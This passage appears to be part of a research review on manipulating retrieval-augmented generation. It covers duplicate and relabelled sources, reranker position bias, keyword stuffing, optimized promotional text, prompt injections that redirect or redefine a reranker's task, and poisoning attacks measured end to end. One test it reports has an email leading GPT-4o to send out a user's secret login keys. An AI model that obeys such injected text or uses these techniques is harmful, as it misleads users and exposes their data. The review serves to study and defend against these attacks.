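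Retrieved passages rarely come with such a history. Metales and colleagues checked 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles left out many that would have matched. In a labeled sample, most of the matches came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

The researchers also had a model judge which claims to accept in a simulated stream of news, and showed it only the earliest report from each group of copies. This filtering cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from 57% to 33%, while the share of truths it accepted barely changed. The filtering did not help against paraphrased copies, because the software that grouped the copies compared wording. In a separate test, that software detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles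 that a language model had rewritten.

### Source names and authors

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, compared how source labels and repetition influence a model's answers. They gave pairs of tables to 13 open models. The tables in each pair differed in one fact about an invented person, place or thing, and each table was attributed to an invented source. They measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer. Most models gave the most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 also favored newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

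Repeating a claim once could reverse this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice against one table from a government agency, the models favored the social media claim. Identical tables from two different users had about the same effect. But when the researchers put both users' names on a single table, the models mostly favored the government's claim. The models were swayed by the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it, so merging duplicates and listing all their sources would remove most of the advantage.

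Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2%.

Author labels also affect which passages a model cites. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral ten documents per question, only one of which contained the answer, and labeled each one as written by a human or by a language model. Attribution bias is the change in citation quality when the two labels trade places:

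attribution bias = mean over questions of (M with the relevant document labeled human and the others labeled LLM − M with the labels swapped)

Here M is either precision, the share of citations that are correct, or recall, the share of relevant documents that the model cites. A positive result means the model favors documents with a human label. All three models favored them, by about 3 to 18 points depending on the model, dataset and measure. The bias remained when every document came from the same kind of author and only the labels differed. With human-written documents on one dataset, Llama 3's precision was 57.4% when the relevant document had the human label and 45.7% when it had the LLM label. The share of correct answers changed much less, from 80.8% to 78.4%. The other nine documents didn't support a rival answer, so the results are better evidence about citations than about which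 of two contradictory claims a model believes. The models tested are also older.

Real brand names also influence models' actions. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found strong preferences for particular news outlets, journals and shops, especially in large models. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the web and choose products, hotels and papers. They compared pairs of results in which only one met an extra requirement of the user's request. When the worse result came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it avoided, the models picked the worse one 68% of the time at the median. With the sources reversed, they picked the worse one 2% of the time. Labeling the same content with a preferred source made every model choose it more often. Most of the models preferred Booking.com and many avoided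 Expedia, so changing a source name can change which hotel a travel assistant books.

Using a source's name can be reasonable, since an encyclopedia is generally more reliable than an anonymous blog. But a model can identify the more reliable source without using that information to choose between passages. Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave one source a record of seven correct reports out of eight and the other a record of four, then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, yet the swap changed none of its choices, while it reversed all of GPT-6 Sol's.

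### The model's closed-book answer

A false passage also has to compete with the closed-book answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe this competition with an equation. For the answer that a passage proposes and any rival answer,

log odds after = w × log odds before + t

where w is the weight on the model's earlier odds and t is the push that the passage gives to the answer it proposes. Under Bayes' rule w would be 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65, which means that the models discounted their own earlier view whenever outside evidence arrived.

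Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for Paris over Madrid, and w is 0.4. Before counting the effect of passage B, the odds shrink to 1,000^0.4, or about 16 to 1, so B must multiply the odds of Madrid by more than 16 for the model to favor Madrid. For an obscure fact with starting odds of 3 to 1, multiplying by 1.6 would be enough. w may be different for questions about landmarks, but the comparison shows why false passages should work best where the model knows little, or where they repeat a mistake it was already likely to make.

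Models can adopt a wrong answer even when they are able to recognize it as wrong. On logic problems, they adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

A true passage doesn't always help a model that lacks the answer. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave Gemma3-27B one relevant document for each trivia question it couldn't answer alone, and it still got 27.8% of them wrong. They found that relevant documents mostly reinforce what a model already knows.

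Naphade reports that documents sway larger models less, but one of the main numbers looks doubtful. The average shift given for Llama 3.1 70B is 0.0074, almost exactly the difference between its average probability of "yes" without documents (0.681) and with them (0.688). Shifts toward "yes" and "no" cancel out in that difference, yet the model changed its answer on 12.1% of the questions.

### Changing the winner without changing a fact

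In the running example, Paris has every advantage except date. Two of the three passages support it, one of them comes from an encyclopedia, and Paris is almost certainly the model's closed-book answer.

A single duplicate can change which answer most of the passages support. Suppose the travel blog's post also appears on a second site, and the reranker gives the copy the same score as B, an 8. The copy then outranks D, which has a 7. With a cutoff of three, the generator reads A, B and the copy, so it loses D, a true passage, and most of what it reads now supports Madrid. LlamaIndex's sentence-window step could have a similar effect by accident, because it returns two passages with nearly the same text when two neighboring sentences in the blog post both match the question.

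Source names can also affect which passage a model believes. A step that swaps the names on A and B would attribute Madrid to the encyclopedia and Paris to the travel blog. LangChain's default leaves out the names, which removes the encyclopedia's advantage and hides any sign that two passages come from the same site. The effect of reordering is less predictable, since putting B first would make some models more likely to believe it and others less likely.

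The blog's owner can publish copies of its text on several sites but can't change the label on the encyclopedia's passage. An intruder between the retriever and the prompt can both add copies and swap labels. Comparing each passage's wording with the stored original would miss both changes, because every factual sentence is intact. Asking the model which passage persuaded it is not a reliable alternative. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, it named the right one for only 26% of the questions.

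## How text inside a document can change its rank

The travel blog's owner can't reorder the passages directly, but the reranker uses the blog's text to rank them. The blog's false passage about Madrid is only one point behind the encyclopedia's. A small increase in its score would put it first, and with a cutoff of one, the generator would receive only that passage. How easily a page's text can raise its rank depends partly on how the reranker compares passages.

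### Four ways to rank with a language model

Pointwise reranking shows the model the question and one passage at a time. The score often comes from the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the passage is relevant. A hundred passages need a hundred calls, and no passage can affect another's score. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) points out two drawbacks. Scores from separate calls have to be comparable, which is harder than choosing correctly between two passages. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which services such as GPT-4 did not provide.

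In pairwise reranking, the model reads two passages and picks the more relevant one. Comparing every pair among 100 passages takes 4,950 calls, or twice that if the software submits each pair in both orders to offset positional bias. In setwise reranking, the model picks the most relevant passage from a small set, and a sorting algorithm builds the full ranking from many such choices. In listwise reranking, the model reads a numbered list of passages and writes out the numbers in order of relevance. LlamaIndex's reranker combines pointwise and listwise reranking, because the model reads passages together but scores each one.

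### Why the incoming order affects the outgoing order

A listwise reranker can only order as many passages as the model can handle at once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) ordered longer lists with a sliding window that moves from the end of the list to the front. With ten passages, a window of four and a step of two, the model orders positions 7–10, then 5–8, then 3–6, then 1–4. Neighboring windows share two positions, so only the best two passages from each window move on to the next.

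Suppose the model never makes a mistake, and number the passages by their true relevance, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). If they arrive in the right order, nothing moves. If they arrive in reverse, this happens:

| Window | List afterwards, positions 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Start | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Positions 7–10 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, **1, 2, 3, 4** |
| Positions 5–8 | 10, 9, 8, 7, **1, 2, 5, 6**, 3, 4 |
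| Positions 3–6 | 10, 9, **1, 2, 7, 8**, 5, 6, 3, 4 |
| Positions 1–4 | **1, 2, 9, 10**, 7, 8, 5, 6, 3, 4 |

Passages 3 and 4 end up at the bottom even though the model ranked them correctly, because they shared their first window with two better passages and were not ranked again. With a cutoff of three, the generator receives the best, second-best and second-worst passages. A true passage could be cut in the same way if it shares a window with two passages that only look better.

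Further passes correct these ordering errors. According to *RankLLM* (2025), the number of passes needed for a complete sort is the list length divided by the difference between window size and step size. That gives five here, although this particular list needs only four. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) found the same problem in a real reranker that made one pass. Many relevant passages stayed near their starting positions and rose only within one or two windows.

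Researchers usually measure the quality of a ranking with normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Human assessors first grade each passage's relevance, for instance from 0 to 3. If g_i is the grade of the passage in place i, then for the first ten places

DCG@10 = Σ_{i=1}^{10} g_i / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible order)

Some versions use 2^(g_i) − 1 in place of g_i. If only one passage is relevant, the score is 1 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth. Many papers multiply the score by 100. The grades measure relevance, not truth, so a passage with the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid could get a high grade.

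In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, GPT-3.5-Turbo reranked 100 passages from a keyword search and scored 65.8. When the researchers first shuffled the passages, the score fell to 25.2, and when they reversed them, it fell to 32.8. The keyword search alone had scored 50.6, so reranking the shuffled or reversed list gave worse results than leaving the keyword search's order unchanged. The model's own choices must have depended on the order in which it read the passages, because the sliding window can't explain the drop. The window held 20 passages and moved 10 at a time, so ten passages carried over at each step, and a model that made no mistakes would have found the right top ten from any starting order. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) reports a similar effect in a reranker that read all 100 passages at once. Its score fell from 72.6 to 20.3 after shuffling and to 5.3 after reversal.

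Some rerankers are much less sensitive to input order. In *ListT5* (2024), shuffling the input lowered a GPT-3.5 reranker's score by 8.8 points on average over several test sets. The paper's own model, which ranks passages through a series of small tournaments, lost only 0.4. But order still affects recent rerankers. Reversing the input lowered the score of the reranker in *ResRank* (2026) by more than 6 points on average, although the paper notes that retrievers normally return passages in a roughly sensible order. Bito, Ren and He (2026) found in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that reducing a model's average preference for certain positions isn't enough to make its rankings consistent.

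### Search terms and unrelated text

Stuffing a page with search terms is one of the oldest ways to fool a search engine. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested whether it still works. They inserted a question into random passages unrelated to it, then had four pointwise rerankers score each altered passage against 100 passages from a keyword search. MonoT5-base put the altered passage first in 7.6% of trials when the question appeared once at the start, and in 29.3% when it appeared three times. It never put the passage first when the question appeared once at the end. With three copies of the question, scrambled words worked better than random passages on MonoT5-large, which put them first in 39.0% of trials, compared with 27.2% for the random passages.

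GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which graded each passage from 0 to 3, almost never gave a high grade to passages stuffed with search terms. They gave high grades much more often to passages that answered the question but also contained unrelated sentences. GPT-4o gave the top grade to 53% of such passages when the unrelated sentence came first and to 31% when it came last. Adding a second unrelated sentence at the start didn't lower its grades. A high grade is reasonable because a reader can still find the answer, but a perfect one is harder to justify. In a separate comparison using inserted sentences of similar length, GPT-4o gave the top grade to 63% of passages with a random sentence and 41% of those with a potentially hateful one.

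A page that already ranks well can be used to carry an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement or an instruction meant for the generator, though adding the sentence doesn't raise the page's rank. In *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) measured how far such additions lower it. When they added a standard promotional sentence to the start of a document, a MonoT5 reranker moved the document down by 12.9 places on average. At the end of the document, the same kind of sentence lowered the rank by only 4.6 places, and one that GPT-3.5 had written to suit the document lowered it by 1.8. In keyword search, the standard sentence lowered the rank by about 17 places wherever it stood, because keyword search counts words without regard to position. Parry and colleagues suggest that attention makes text seem more relevant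 to the reranker when it follows a relevant sentence.

### Optimized wording

*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that promotes a product by adding up to 30 tokens to its description. The software chooses tokens that make the model more likely to name that product first and that read like a natural continuation. This requires access to a model's internals. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then each ranked shuffled lists of ten books, cameras or coffee machines.

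With no added text, a product should rank 5.5th on average. With the optimized text, the average rank was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and the type of product. Extra length alone didn't improve the rank. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank was 5.8 with text optimized only for readability, 5.0 with text optimized only for rank, and 3.7 with text optimized for both. In a survey comparing the new method's text with an earlier method's, 77% of responses picked the earlier method's text as more artificial, and 6% picked the new method's.

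The original tests of the two earlier methods always put the promoted product last in the list. When Xing and colleagues shuffled the products, one of those methods gave average ranks between 5.6 and 6.9, slightly worse than adding nothing. Its apparent success in the original tests may have been partly due to the product's position.

The optimized text worked about as well on other small models as on the one used to write it, but it didn't promote the product on GPT-5.1. The average rank there was 5.76, worse than the paper's baseline of 5.5. Xing and colleagues call this partial effectiveness because the rival method did worse still, at 5.95. They don't claim a reliable attack on commercial models. The software also tended to reuse the same selling points for unrelated products, which a search for duplicate phrases could expose.

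### Instructions aimed at the reranker

A page can also contain a prompt injection aimed at the reranker. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides these attacks into two classes. In the first, the inserted text replaces the task of judging relevance with a simpler one whose answer is the attacker's passage. In the second, the model still ranks passages, but the inserted text redefines what counts as relevant. The attacker needs some idea of the answer format the reranker expects for the first class, while the second works with any of the formats tested.

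Qian and colleagues attribute both to two weaknesses. The model may fail to separate a passage's content from the operator's instructions, and it may not keep following the original instructions when others conflict with them. Comparing passages exposes these weaknesses because it puts text from several authors in the same prompt as the operator's question.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended these experiments in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. They tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and two Flan-T5 models. For each setting, they built 4,096 trials from a public search benchmark, with two passages per trial in the pairwise scheme and four in the others. They first recorded the model's choice, then inserted the attack text into a passage it had not chosen.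 The table shows how often the altered passage became the top choice when the attack text was at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairs, task redirected | Pairs, criteria redefined | Sets, task redirected | Sets, criteria redefined | Lists, criteria redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
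| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | no valid output |

Most of these rates are close to the original ones. The largest discrepancy in the pairwise tests is for Qwen3 8B with redefined criteria, where Qian and colleagues found 26.8%. The table omits redirected tasks in lists because the original attack text for that setting contained an error. Yin and colleagues corrected the error but left the setting out of further analysis because the new text no longer matched the others. They also left out pointwise rerankers because these attacks target comparisons, so the table doesn't show how those rerankers would respond to instructions.

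Yin and colleagues roughly confirmed Qian and colleagues' finding that the attack works wherever the text stands in the passage. In pairs, placement made little difference for most models, although the attack's success rate on Qwen3 32B with redefined criteria fell from 95.4% to 57.9% when the text moved from the end to the start. In sets, text at the end usually worked better, often by 10 to 20 points. Tamber and Lin found the opposite for search terms, which worked best at the start. The reranking prompt usually comes after the passages or repeats the question after them, so an instruction at the end of a passage may work better because it is more recent, but neither study tested that.

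Shorter passages were generally easier to exploit, probably because the inserted text made up a larger share of each one. The highest success rates came from a collection whose entries average 50 words. This matters for RAG because retrievers usually return short excerpts.

### From a single choice to a whole ranking

Yin and colleagues next measured the effect on complete rankings. A keyword search supplied 100 passages per question, and 15 models reranked them by choosing from sets of four. The researchers inserted the attack text into every passage that human assessors had graded irrelevant. Averaged over models and attacks, nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295, below the keyword search's own score of 0.506. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.729 to 0.074 under the worst attack. For 14 of the 15 models, attack text at the end of the passages did more damage than attack text at the start.

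The average understates the damage to most models because it includes three that hardly changed, Gemma 3 1B and the two Flan-T5 models. Gemma 3 1B failed to produce valid output and ranked badly even without an attack. Without those three, the average falls from 0.69 to 0.23.

Only the Flan-T5 models both ranked passages well and resisted the attacks. Flan-T5 XL scored 0.695 without an attack and between 0.691 and 0.714 with one. Yin and colleagues suggest that its encoder, which reads the text in both directions, reduces the influence of whatever comes last, and that its training may help it detect text that doesn't belong. It may also be worse at following unusual instructions. Neither Flan-T5 model could produce a ranked list in the required format, even with unaltered passages. The encoder-decoder design doesn't protect against every manipulation, since the MonoT5 rerankers that Tamber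 and Lin fooled with repeated questions also use it. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, was as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar size.

Causing these losses would take an unusually powerful attacker, one who knows which of the 100 passages are irrelevant and can edit all of them. Yin and colleagues say this is unlikely in practice. The trials with two or four passages are closer to the blog owner's position, because only one passage changes. But in those trials the page has already reached the reranker, and the results don't show whether its new rank would change the final answer.

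Qian and colleagues ran one small test on real web pages. For each of ten searches, they took Google's top ten results, had Llama 3 rank them by comparing pairs, and added text that redefined the ranking criteria to the end of the page in last place. Across eleven versions of the ranking prompt, the page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8B model and 0.8 to 2.3 places with the 70B model. These gains fell far short of the near-certain success in the benchmark trials. The inserted text may have had less effect because whole web pages are much longer than benchmark passages.

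### Why better instruction-followers can be easier to manipulate

Qian and colleagues concluded from their main experiments that stronger models are more vulnerable. One reason is that a model can obey an inserted instruction only if it can understand it and produce the required answer. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found this in a different setting, where models write questions and answers about a document. Compliance with a competing instruction in the document rose from 26% for Qwen3 1.7B to 74% for the 4B model and 95% for the 32B model. The smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction.

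The reranking results partly fit this explanation. Redirecting the model to a simple task worked even on the 1.7B model when it compared passages in pairs. Redefining relevance, which requires the model to apply a new standard while it compares passages, worked on that model only 3.3% of the time but on the 32B model 95.4% of the time. However, it also worked in 75.3% of trials on the even smaller Qwen3 0.6B, which ability alone can't explain.

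Losses in ranking quality can also make stronger models look more vulnerable than they are, because a better reranker starts from a higher score. Under attack, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 32B had almost the same average nDCG@10, 0.249 and 0.244. The larger model lost more mainly because it started at 0.716 and the smaller one at 0.550. In the Gemma 3 family, the larger model was in fact more vulnerable. The 27B model's average fell to 0.173 under attack, while the 4B model's was 0.406.

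In other tests, larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. In the test on web pages, the larger Llama model was more robust. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that prompt injections succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen 2.5 7B and 42.5% against a compressed version of the 14B model. They succeeded only 27.1% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the ordinary task about as well. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents rather than rerankers, the success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

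How easily a model can be attacked seems to depend more on its training than on its size. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models and found that the one best at following instructions was the easiest to attack on every benchmark. Fine-tuning against prompt injection then lowered the attack success rate for all three. In Yin and colleagues' trials, attacks almost always succeeded against rerankers using Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, but these models are several generations behind current ones, and the results may not apply to rerankers built on newer models.

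## What survives retrieval, reranking and the cutoff together

Suppose the travel blog's owner finds a sentence that makes the reranker put passage B first. If the sentence is off topic, adding it could lower B's retrieval score so much that the retriever no longer returns B, and the reranker would never receive it. Most of the reranking experiments described so far could not reveal this problem, because the researchers gave the altered passage directly to the reranker.

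Yin and colleagues designed *Can It Reach the Generator?* to measure it. For an attacked document to succeed, the retriever must return it among the top n documents, the reranker must place it among the top k, and the answer must name it. Each condition depends on the one before, so the overall success rate is a product:

P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(in top k, if retrieved) × P(named, if in top k)

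Text that gets past each stage 80% of the time therefore succeeds in only 51% of cases.

A frozen-context test gives the edited document directly to the generator, so it covers only the last stage. An end-to-end test returns the document to the collection, reindexes it and runs every stage. Yin and colleagues report that earlier studies of attacks that promote a product in an assistant's recommendations all used frozen contexts, and that the strongest attacks succeeded about 80% of the time.

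### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

The test collection came from Amazon's product search and included human ratings of how well each product fits each query. Yin and colleagues used 200 queries with keyword retrieval and 200 with vector retrieval, with 55 in both sets. The retriever passed on ten products, a listwise reranker ordered them, and the generator received the top five and had to recommend three. Qwen3-8B was both reranker and generator.

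For each query, the researchers edited the product that the reranker had placed tenth. In separate runs, they edited the one in sixth place, just below the cutoff. Neither product would have reached the generator without the edit, so if the answer names the edited product, the edit must be responsible.

They compared seven kinds of text. One was Qian and colleagues' fixed override text, which redefines relevance and is the same for every product. In three methods, CORE-Review, CORE-Reason and TAP, a language model rewrites the text several times, guided by the target's responses. The other three, including RAF from Xing and colleagues' paper, choose about 30 tokens using a model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the output. The table gives percentages averaged over the two retrievers.

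| Attack text | Starting 10th: retriever returns it | Starting 10th: reranker puts it in top five | Starting 10th: answer names it | Starting 6th: answer names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Reason | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| CORE-Review | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 66.3 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.3 |
| Fixed override text | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 29.0 |
| RAF (gradients) | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
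| SRP (gradients) | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| STS (gradients) | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

On average, 79.9% of the attacked products that started tenth survived retrieval. The fixed text did worst at this stage because it is unrelated to the query and dilutes the words that are related. CORE-Reason did best because its text tends to repeat the query, which makes retrievers rank it higher. It was the only method that did better end to end than with retrieval frozen, by about 4 points.

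The fixed text also did worse with the reranker than a test with frozen retrieval would suggest. When the researchers froze retrieval so that the attacked product was always tenth in the reranker's input, the reranker moved it into the top five 69% of the time. When retrieval ran normally, the reranker did so for only 35% of the products that survived retrieval. Position may explain part of the gap, because this reranker favored attacked text near the end of its input, where frozen retrieval always put the product.

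The gradient-based attacks are poor evidence that retrieval and reranking protect the generator, because they were weak at every stage in this setup. Yin and colleagues say the attacks collapse because retrieval filters some of them out and the reranker demotes the rest. But retrieval can't be the main cause, since the attacks succeeded only about 1% to 2% of the time even with retrieval frozen. They also did badly without a reranker. When the generator read all ten products directly, its answer named the attacked product between 1% and 14% of the time, compared with 30% if it had chosen three of the ten at random.

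In the attacks that worked, products that reached the top five made it into the answer more often than the 60% expected if the generator picked three of the five at random. The rate was 76% to 79% for the CORE products, 72% for the fixed-text products and 94% for the TAP products. For most of these methods, getting past the reranker was the harder part, and only TAP clearly had a strong effect on the generator as well.

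Starting position also matters, because a page that already ranks fairly well loses much less at the retrieval stage. The paper's main figures are for products that started tenth, where a small drop in the retriever's score is enough to lose the place. Averaged over all seven attacks, success for these products was 23% end to end and 30% with retrieval frozen. Products that started sixth survived retrieval 88.5% of the time, and their average success was 33% both end to end and with retrieval frozen.

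### What the reranker adds and the cutoff removes

In another test, Yin and colleagues kept retrieval fixed and changed only the later steps. The generator received the ten products in the retriever's order, the same ten in the reranker's order, or only the reranker's top five.

Reranking raised the average success rate by 16.5 points, because the reranker moved attacked products up the list before the generator read them. The fixed text, TAP and the two CORE methods gained 25.5 points on average, while the gradient-based attacks gained 4.5. Cutting the list to five then lowered the average by 4.6 points. The cutoff hardly affected the fixed text, which the reranker usually put in the top five. TAP lost 17 points, because the reranker often left its products in places six to ten, and it ended up 5.8 points worse than with no reranker.

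A reranker can therefore make an attack stronger or weaker, depending on whether the attack text also scores well with the reranker. The 16.5- and 4.6-point figures apply only when retrieval is frozen, and they don't measure the reranker's share of the end-to-end results.

### The reranker and the generator favored opposite positions

Yin and colleagues also tested whether an attacked product's place in the input matters. They made two versions of a list of ten products, one with the attacked product in sixth place and one with it in tenth, by swapping it with the product in the other place. They gave each version to the reranker, and separately to the generator without any reranking. The table shows how often attacked products that originally ranked tenth came out in the top three.

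| Attack text | Reranker, product read 6th | Reranker, product read 10th | Generator, product read 6th | Generator, product read 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Reason | 42.8% | 58.8% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| CORE-Review | 43.5% | 61.5% | 40.2% | 30.2% |
| TAP | 40.0% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Fixed override text | 31.2% | 66.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |

Placing attacked text later helped it with the reranker but hurt it with the generator. Moving the product from sixth to tenth place lowered its success rate with the generator in all 14 comparisons, which covered seven attacks on two groups of products. The same move raised its success rate with the reranker in 13 comparisons and made no difference in one, though the gains for gradient-based text were tiny.

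Both components were the same model, so the difference must come from the task or the prompt. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's positional bias in one role applies in another. In this pipeline, the two biases together help the attacker, because the reranker tends to promote attacked text from the end of the retriever's list, which puts it early in the generator's input.

The experiment covered only two positions, so it doesn't show what happens to a product in first place. Every list also contained an attacked product, so the experiment doesn't rule out the same pattern for ordinary products.

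The last column is also the closest thing in the paper to a true frozen-context test. TAP succeeded 77.5% of the time there, but only 40.3% end to end. The other two attacks did better end to end than in the frozen test: CORE-Reason rose from 30.5% to 53.5%, and CORE-Review from 30.2% to 46.8%. The comparison is rough, because the generator read ten products in one test and five in the other, but it suggests that frozen tests can understate an attack as well as overstate it. Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the threat, which fits TAP better than it fits CORE-Reason and CORE-Review, the two attacks that did best end to end.

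### Attacks designed for every stage

Most of the attacks in that study were not designed to pass a retriever and a reranker. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attack designed to pass both. Their attacks plant a false answer to a factual question, which is closer to the Madrid example than product promotion is.

Three earlier attacks succeeded 88% to 94% of the time on a system with only a retriever and a generator, using GPT-4o as the generator and questions from Google users. The same attacks succeeded only 13% to 32% of the time when the system also had a reranker and chunking, which means splitting documents into short pieces before indexing them. The new attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on the simple system and 92.2% on the full one. Results were similar on two other sets of questions and with five other generators.

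Chunking weakens the older attacks because it can separate the words that match the question from the false claim. Nie and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio:

signal retention = (similarity between the question and the best single chunk) / (similarity between the question and the whole document)

With chunks of 128 characters, the median was about 0.3 for the three earlier attacks and 0.81 for the new one, whose passages still make sense when the software cuts them apart. The new attack also optimizes its text for a reranker. Its success rate fell from 92% to 56% without that optimization, and to 14% when it optimized for retrieval alone. Because the researchers added chunking and reranking together, their main comparison doesn't show how much each weakened the older attacks.

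The reported attack success rates can include answers that are also correct. On the simple system, one earlier attack had a success rate of 88.2%, while GPT-4o's accuracy under that attack was still 32.6%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the answers must have counted as both correct and successfully attacked. An answer that mentions both cities could count this way. Zhou and colleagues' misleading rate would exclude such answers.

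*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a 2026 ICML paper, also reports that reranking can greatly weaken earlier attacks, but that very small wording changes can help a misleading document get past it. An attack using such changes was more effective than existing ones across several datasets, generators and rerankers, and could still work when the attacker inserted only one document. *Confundo* (2026) adds that earlier studies assumed the system would index the planted text word for word and that the attacker would know the exact question.

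A reranker doesn't always have such a large effect. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) inserted one fluent, on-topic document per question. The document reached the retriever's top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. Adding a reranker lowered these rates by 11.4 and 10.7 percentage points, respectively. A reranker scores text by how relevant it seems, so it is less likely to demote a document that reads like a normal answer.

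Qian also shows that an attack's success rate can change greatly with the test, so the rate means little without a description of the pipeline and the scoring. PoisonedRAG, one of the older attacks, originally had a success rate of 97%, with five planted documents per question and success scored by a simple search for the target words in the answer. With one document and a language model judging whether the answer endorsed the false claim, the rate was 48.2%. In Nie and colleagues' tests with a similar generator, the rate was 91.3% without chunking and reranking and 13.6% with them.

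*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) focuses on retrieval. On 11 standard search collections, the retriever never returned a hostile instruction that hadn't been optimized for retrieval. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' finding that 59% of products with a fixed instruction survived, because they attached the instruction to products that the retriever already ranked in its top ten, while Chang and colleagues started with the instruction alone.

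They then put a short string of tokens in front of the instruction to make the text more similar to one particular question. Their software samples many strings, keeps those that bring the text closest to the question, and then samples similar ones. This needs only ordinary access to the embedding model, which turns text into vectors, and can cost as little as $0.21 per question. The retriever then returned the text in its top five nearly 100% of the time across all 11 collections and eight embedding models.

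In one test with several cooperating agents, a single email made GPT-4o send out the user's secret login keys in more than 80% of trials, even though the user had only asked for a summary of emails on a common topic. The test was end to end, but the system sent its top five search results straight to the model, so the result doesn't show that the same string would get past a reranker. A reranker reads the words themselves and might give a low score to a string chosen only for its vector.

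The attacks in these studies mostly need more than the ability to publish a page. Chang and colleagues' attacker has to know the question and be able to query the embedding model the target uses. In Nie and colleagues' main setting, the attacker has stand-in models of the same type as the target's. Publicly available retrievers and rerankers make these requirements easier to meet, but the blog's owner wouldn't necessarily know which ones the travel assistant uses.

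### How inserted passages push others out

An inserted passage can also change the answer just by making the cutoff, because that pushes another passage out. With a cutoff of three, someone could publish three true passages about the Las Vegas replica. If all three outranked A and D, the generator would receive no passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) measured this displacement on 452 controversial questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages. Software wrote passages that were meant to be factually correct but argue for one side, and inserted 1, 5 or 10 of them per question. The system then gave the top five passages to the generator, with no reranker. Average recall of relevant original passages was 0.64 without an attack, and the inserted passages reduced it by 15% to 98%. The smallest reduction is about what replacing one of the five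 passages would cause, while the largest left almost none of the relevant originals.

Checking facts doesn't solve this. An automated fact-checker confirmed 73% to 79% of the checkable sentences in the inserted passages, compared with 63% in the original ones. Wu and Saxena tried a common method for choosing more varied passages, which penalizes those that resemble passages already chosen. It let in far fewer inserted passages, but recall still fell by 47% to 65%, partly because one-sided passages can use different arguments and wording.

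The missing passages do change the answers. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, inserted documents on one side of 42 contested topics and asked five questions about each. Human reviewers checked 252 of the 588 documents and judged that their sources supported the claims in all of them. The researchers scored the answers as

s = (supporting answers − opposing answers) / (all answers that could be scored)

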